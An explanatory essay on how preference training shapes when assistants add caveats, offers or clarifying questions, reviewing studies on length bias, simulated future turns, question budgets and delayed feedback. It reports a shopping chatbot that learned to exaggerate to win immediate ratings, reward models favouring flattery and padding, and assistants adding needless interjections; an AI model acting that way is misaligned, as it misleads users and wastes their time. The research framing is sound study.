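Raters also judge one turn at a time. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) describes the standard practice, in which raters read a conversation and rank candidates for the next reply. They may compare a clarifying question with a complete answer, but they never learn whether the answer rested on a wrong guess. This practice is well documented, but the researchers only speculate that it makes models ask too few questions.

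Preference datasets rarely include silence as one of the options that raters compare. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that a dataset can measure a preference only for something that differs between the paired replies. If both replies offer help, the rater's choice shows which offer the rater prefers, but not whether the assistant should have made one. This limit follows from how comparisons work, but how much it adds to needless interjections is unknown.

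The harm may also become apparent only after the user has rated the assistant. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people use a chatbot to shop for products whose features they couldn't see, such as a television that had to have 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had learned to exaggerate. Its users rated it 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding, but once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the average rating fell to 2.65, and the regret rate was 64%. A needless offer of tests may also seem helpful until the programmer discovers how much time it took, but the experiment covered only shopping advice and did not include such offers.

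### A bias towards longer replies

Caveats and offers make replies longer, so preference training should reinforce them if raters favour length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings from 2024 that raters chose longer replies disproportionately often and that training greatly amplified a slight skew towards length in the data. The skew can be less than 2%, as in the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, where chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

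Reward models can nevertheless favour padding that people don't want. Bharadwaj and colleagues made replies wordier without adding substance, then had both models and people choose between versions. The models preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time. The researchers did the same for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across all five features, the average correlation with choices was +0.36 for one reward model and −0.12 for people, which indicates that people slightly disliked these features.

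The training data may be part of the explanation. When only one of two replies used a list, human raters had chosen the reply with the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn to favor lists from this, even if the chosen replies were better for other reasons.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs of replies in which the padded or otherwise inflated one lost. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Developers could do the same for caveats, using pairs that differ only in a needless caveat. They would first have to decide which caveats are needless, and the reward model would learn any mistakes they made.

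A simple penalty on length is riskier. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the length of answers to school mathematics questions without changing whether they were correct. An older reward model favoured wordy answers, but some of the best recent ones had overcorrected and scored them lower. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of correcting for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer reply. A length penalty would count more against the useful caveat about refund code than against "AI can make mistakes", because the useful one is longer.

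### Questions and hedging in preference data

Movva and colleagues found that features other than length affect which replies win in seven widely used preference datasets, so preference training doesn't necessarily encourage an interjection just because it makes a reply longer. They trained a small network to find consistent differences between paired replies, had a language model describe each difference in words, and estimated how much it changed a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant.

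| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

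A caveat could therefore raise a reply's rating by making it longer and lower it by making it less definite. The net effect probably depends on the wording and the rater. The −14 figure also combines honest uncertainty with evasion, which raters are right to penalize. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, including coding questions, so these preferences may not hold for the programmer.

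Raters who mark down clarifying questions may dislike all questions, including useful ones, so their low marks don't show that they have noticed how interruptions disrupt work. The agent that had to choose between two ways of correcting the invoice could save the programmer several minutes by asking about the accountant's rule. If it had learned from choices like those in HH-RLHF, it might guess instead. Preference data can thus teach an assistant to leave out a necessary question as well as to add needless sentences.

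### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi addressed the problem by letting the conversation continue before anyone judged it. For an ambiguous question, such as one about "football", they simulated several users who each meant something different. If the assistant asked for clarification, each simulated user replied and the assistant answered. The label depended on how many users got the answer they wanted, with ties going to the direct answer over the clarifying question.

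They compared this with labels from an ordinary reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The scores below are out of 100 and combine the share of correct answers a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. All these models asked a question every time.

| Base model | Before preference training | Ordinary reward model | Simulated future turns |
|---|---|---|---|
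| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead clearly helped the models ask better questions, but it did less to teach them when to stay quiet. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask a question did so about 56% of the time and scored only 24.3. Its choices matched people's judgement of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

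Apart from the rule for ties, this method does not penalize asking. Suppose five people ask the same thing, a direct answer suits three of them, and a clarifying question leads to the right answer for four. The method labels the clarifying question as the better response. If each person takes two minutes to reply, the five spend ten minutes in total to prevent one wrong answer. That is worthwhile if the wrong answer would have wasted 30 minutes but not if it would have wasted five, yet the label is the same in both cases.

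### Rewards for whole conversations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do charge for the user's effort. During training, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reward for the reply is then

task success − reading and writing + interactivity

The middle term grows with the amount of text in the conversation, up to 1. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

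In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote one immediately, and also converted everything to lower case and removed common words without being asked. The trained model first asked about the details. An AI judge that rated only the immediate reply preferred the first model's answer, which looked more complete, but the question scored much higher on the reward for the whole conversation. This is direct evidence that judging a single turn can penalize a useful question, at least when the judge is an AI.

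The researchers also had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. People using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those using the same model without the training. They took 15.6% less time than people whose assistant had only been told to ask questions. These two time differences imply that the instruction made people about 6% slower than no instruction. Wu and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary questions, and one participant complained of getting the same ones "over and over".

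Participants had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so the experiment couldn't show whether some would have preferred to finish after two. Training also made the model ask more needless questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. If a fifth of a user's requests were ambiguous, about two-thirds of its clarifying questions would be needless. The interactivity term may contribute to the needless questions, since a question makes almost any conversation more interactive.

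### Rewards for useful information

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward what a question achieves. Their method, CIGAsk, takes the user's reply to a question and measures how much it helps a fixed copy of the model predict the correct answer:

information gain = ln P(correct answer with the reply) − ln P(correct answer without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the gain is ln 3 = 1.10. The training multiplies this by 0.3, so the question receives a reward of 0.33. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero.

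This reward can't teach the model when to ask, because a conversation without a question has no gain to measure. Another reward therefore depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous.

| | Ambiguous request | Clear request |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The model doesn't ask | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues tested each part on questions about financial tables, such as one asking for an amount without specifying the year. The last column shows how closely the final answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

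| Rewards used, besides the one for a correct answer | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Reward for when to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The full method gave the best answers but also asked the most needless questions. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so in 100 typical requests the model would ask about 36 questions, 22 of them needless. Raising the rewards and penalties to 0.5 reduced the share of clear requests on which the model asked a question to 18.8%, but it also reduced the share for ambiguous requests to 78.9%.

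The same method was much more selective with a different base model, Gemma 2, producing questions for 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. That would mean about 16 questions per 100 requests, fewer than three of them needless. The answer score was slightly lower, at 0.774, but this is probably the better assistant for someone in the middle of a task.

### A limit on questions during training

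The agents in *Ask Less, Ask Better* had a budget of questions while they worked. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, apply the budget during training, after which the model can ask as it likes. Their method, PPO-Lagrangian, attaches a price to each question and adjusts it after every batch of practice problems:

new price = old price + 0.1 × (average questions asked − budget)

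If the budget is 0.75 questions per problem and the model has been asking 1.25, the penalty per question rises by 0.05. If the model asks fewer questions than the budget allows, the penalty falls, though never below zero. The developer can therefore choose the number of questions per problem without guessing the right penalty. A message with three questions counts as three, so bundling them doesn't lower the penalty.

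The model had to write short programs from descriptions that the benchmark's designers had made vague, contradictory or incomplete. Rajput and Vogelstein trained two copies at each of the budgets below and tested them on 417 problems.

| Budget per problem | Questions asked | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | About 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.78 and 0.72 | 76.1% and 74.8% |
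| 1.0 | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

With a budget of 0.75, both copies asked fewer questions than the original model and wrote better programs. With a budget of 0.5, the model asked about half as many questions as before and did about as well.

In one test problem, the model had to complete a function named triangle_area from the words "Given length of a side and high, return." The original model wasted a question on whether "high" meant height, learned that it did, and still failed to write a complete function. A trained copy wrote the correct function without asking.

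Most of the improvement in the programs probably came from practice rather than the limit, since the model still improved at budgets of 1.5 and 2, where the penalty for questions stayed at zero. The limit did reduce the number of questions. The researchers trained on only 303 problems from a single benchmark, and copies of the model with the same budget differed noticeably, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger experiment.

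The penalty is also the same whether the model asks a question at the start of a job or while the programmer is halfway through writing a function. A developer could penalize the second question more, but the practice problems would have to include a user who is busy.

### Simulated users don't lose their place

In these training methods, language models play the users. Li and colleagues told their simulated users to answer accurately in under 20 words, and Rajput and Vogelstein gave theirs the complete description of each problem. Like the simulated customers in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, these users had no other work to interrupt, so a model could score perfectly in training and still ask questions when they would most disrupt a real user's work.

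The quality of the simulated replies matters too. When Li and colleagues used a smaller model to simulate the user, its replies matched the user's intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. The assistant trained with this model scored 0.677 instead of 0.795 and asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. Busy people also give poor replies, and an assistant trained on those replies might wrongly learn that its questions are useless.

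### Asking people differently

Developers could instead collect preferences from the people whose work is interrupted. Asking a programmer to compare two replies in the middle of a search would interrupt her more than the caveat does, so the assistant could send one version at random and ask her about it when she finishes the task. Developers could also do without ratings and use the outcomes of a randomized trial, such as whether she completed the next step, as a reward.

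Raters should be able to choose silence when they compare an assistant's messages. Suppose they compare an offer to write tests for the whole file with an offer to write one test for the faulty order, and 70% prefer the single test. That offer scores 0.85 higher, so the assistant learns to make it. Now suppose the raters can also choose no message, and only 40% prefer the single test to no message. If silence scores zero, the offer to write the single test scores −0.41 and the offer to test the whole file scores −1.25, so the assistant learns to make neither offer.

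Raters need a realistic setting to compare an interjection with silence. If they see a helpful sentence beside an empty box, they may choose the sentence because the box looks like a failed response. A recording of the user's work up to the interjection would make the choice clearer, although raters would still not be concentrating on the work themselves.

Raters could also judge a response later, after seeing its outcome. Liang and colleagues trained a second shopping chatbot by having a language model simulate what happened after each purchase before asking an AI judge for its preference. People rated this chatbot 3.69 immediately and 3.71 once they knew the outcome, and the regret rate was 23%, compared with 64% for the first chatbot. Its immediate rating was slightly lower than the first chatbot's, so a company that compared only immediate ratings would have released the worse chatbot.

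### Warnings that usually prove unnecessary

Delayed judgements can undervalue warnings that rarely prevent a problem but save hours when they do. Suppose a warning takes a minute to read and check, and one time in 20 it prevents eight hours of repairs. Looking back, 19 users in 20 would have preferred silence, so the warning would score ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 and the assistant would learn to leave it out, even though it saves users 23 minutes on average.

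Preference training wrongly gives equal weight to the vote of a user who lost a minute to a warning and the vote of one whom a warning saved from losing a day's work. Asking people how much time a message saved or lost them would correct this, if they could estimate it. Raters could also judge whether the warning was reasonable given what the assistant knew at the time.

Any penalty on interjections carries a similar risk. The models that Rajput and Vogelstein trained with budgets of zero and 0.25 wrote worse programs than the original model, even though both exceeded their budgets. Training can detect when a model omits a necessary question about a programming exercise, because the program fails a test. But a missing warning about a live database may cause damage only once in thousands of sessions, too rarely for the training to include it. Serious warnings should therefore be exempt from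 the penalty and follow fixed rules, as Fu and colleagues proposed for security warnings.

### One assistant for people who differ

Even a perfect measure of the average cost would suit few people exactly. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the question budgets in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, note that users differ in how much task reward they would give up to save attention, and that nobody knows this amount in advance. They therefore report reward and cost separately instead of combining them into one score.

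Developers can train a single model to follow different preferences. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2025) rewards an agent for completing the task, asking questions that take little effort to answer, and respecting how a particular simulated user likes to interact. On software repair and research tasks, the trained agents scored an average of 16.7 points higher than strong models without this training, including GPT-5. They also adapted to preferences that hadn't appeared in training. Users could then choose a setting such as "ask me everything at the start" for themselves, instead of the developer choosing it for everyone.

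An assistant could also infer the setting. Movva and colleagues used a few choices from each rater to estimate how that person weighed particular features, and these estimates improved predictions of the rater's later choices. Because the features have names, a developer can adjust some without changing others. The assistant could learn that the programmer dislikes closing offers without also learning to agree with her opinions.

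*BA-DPO* (2026) splits raters' bias on a chosen attribute, such as length, into a part they share and each person's deviation from it. Training removes the shared part and uses the deviations to describe individuals. Applied to caveats, this could remove a preference that most raters share only because they aren't busy. But the method can't distinguish a shared bias from a sound judgement. If nearly every rater wants a warning before a command deletes invoices, a developer who declared that preference a bias would remove it too.
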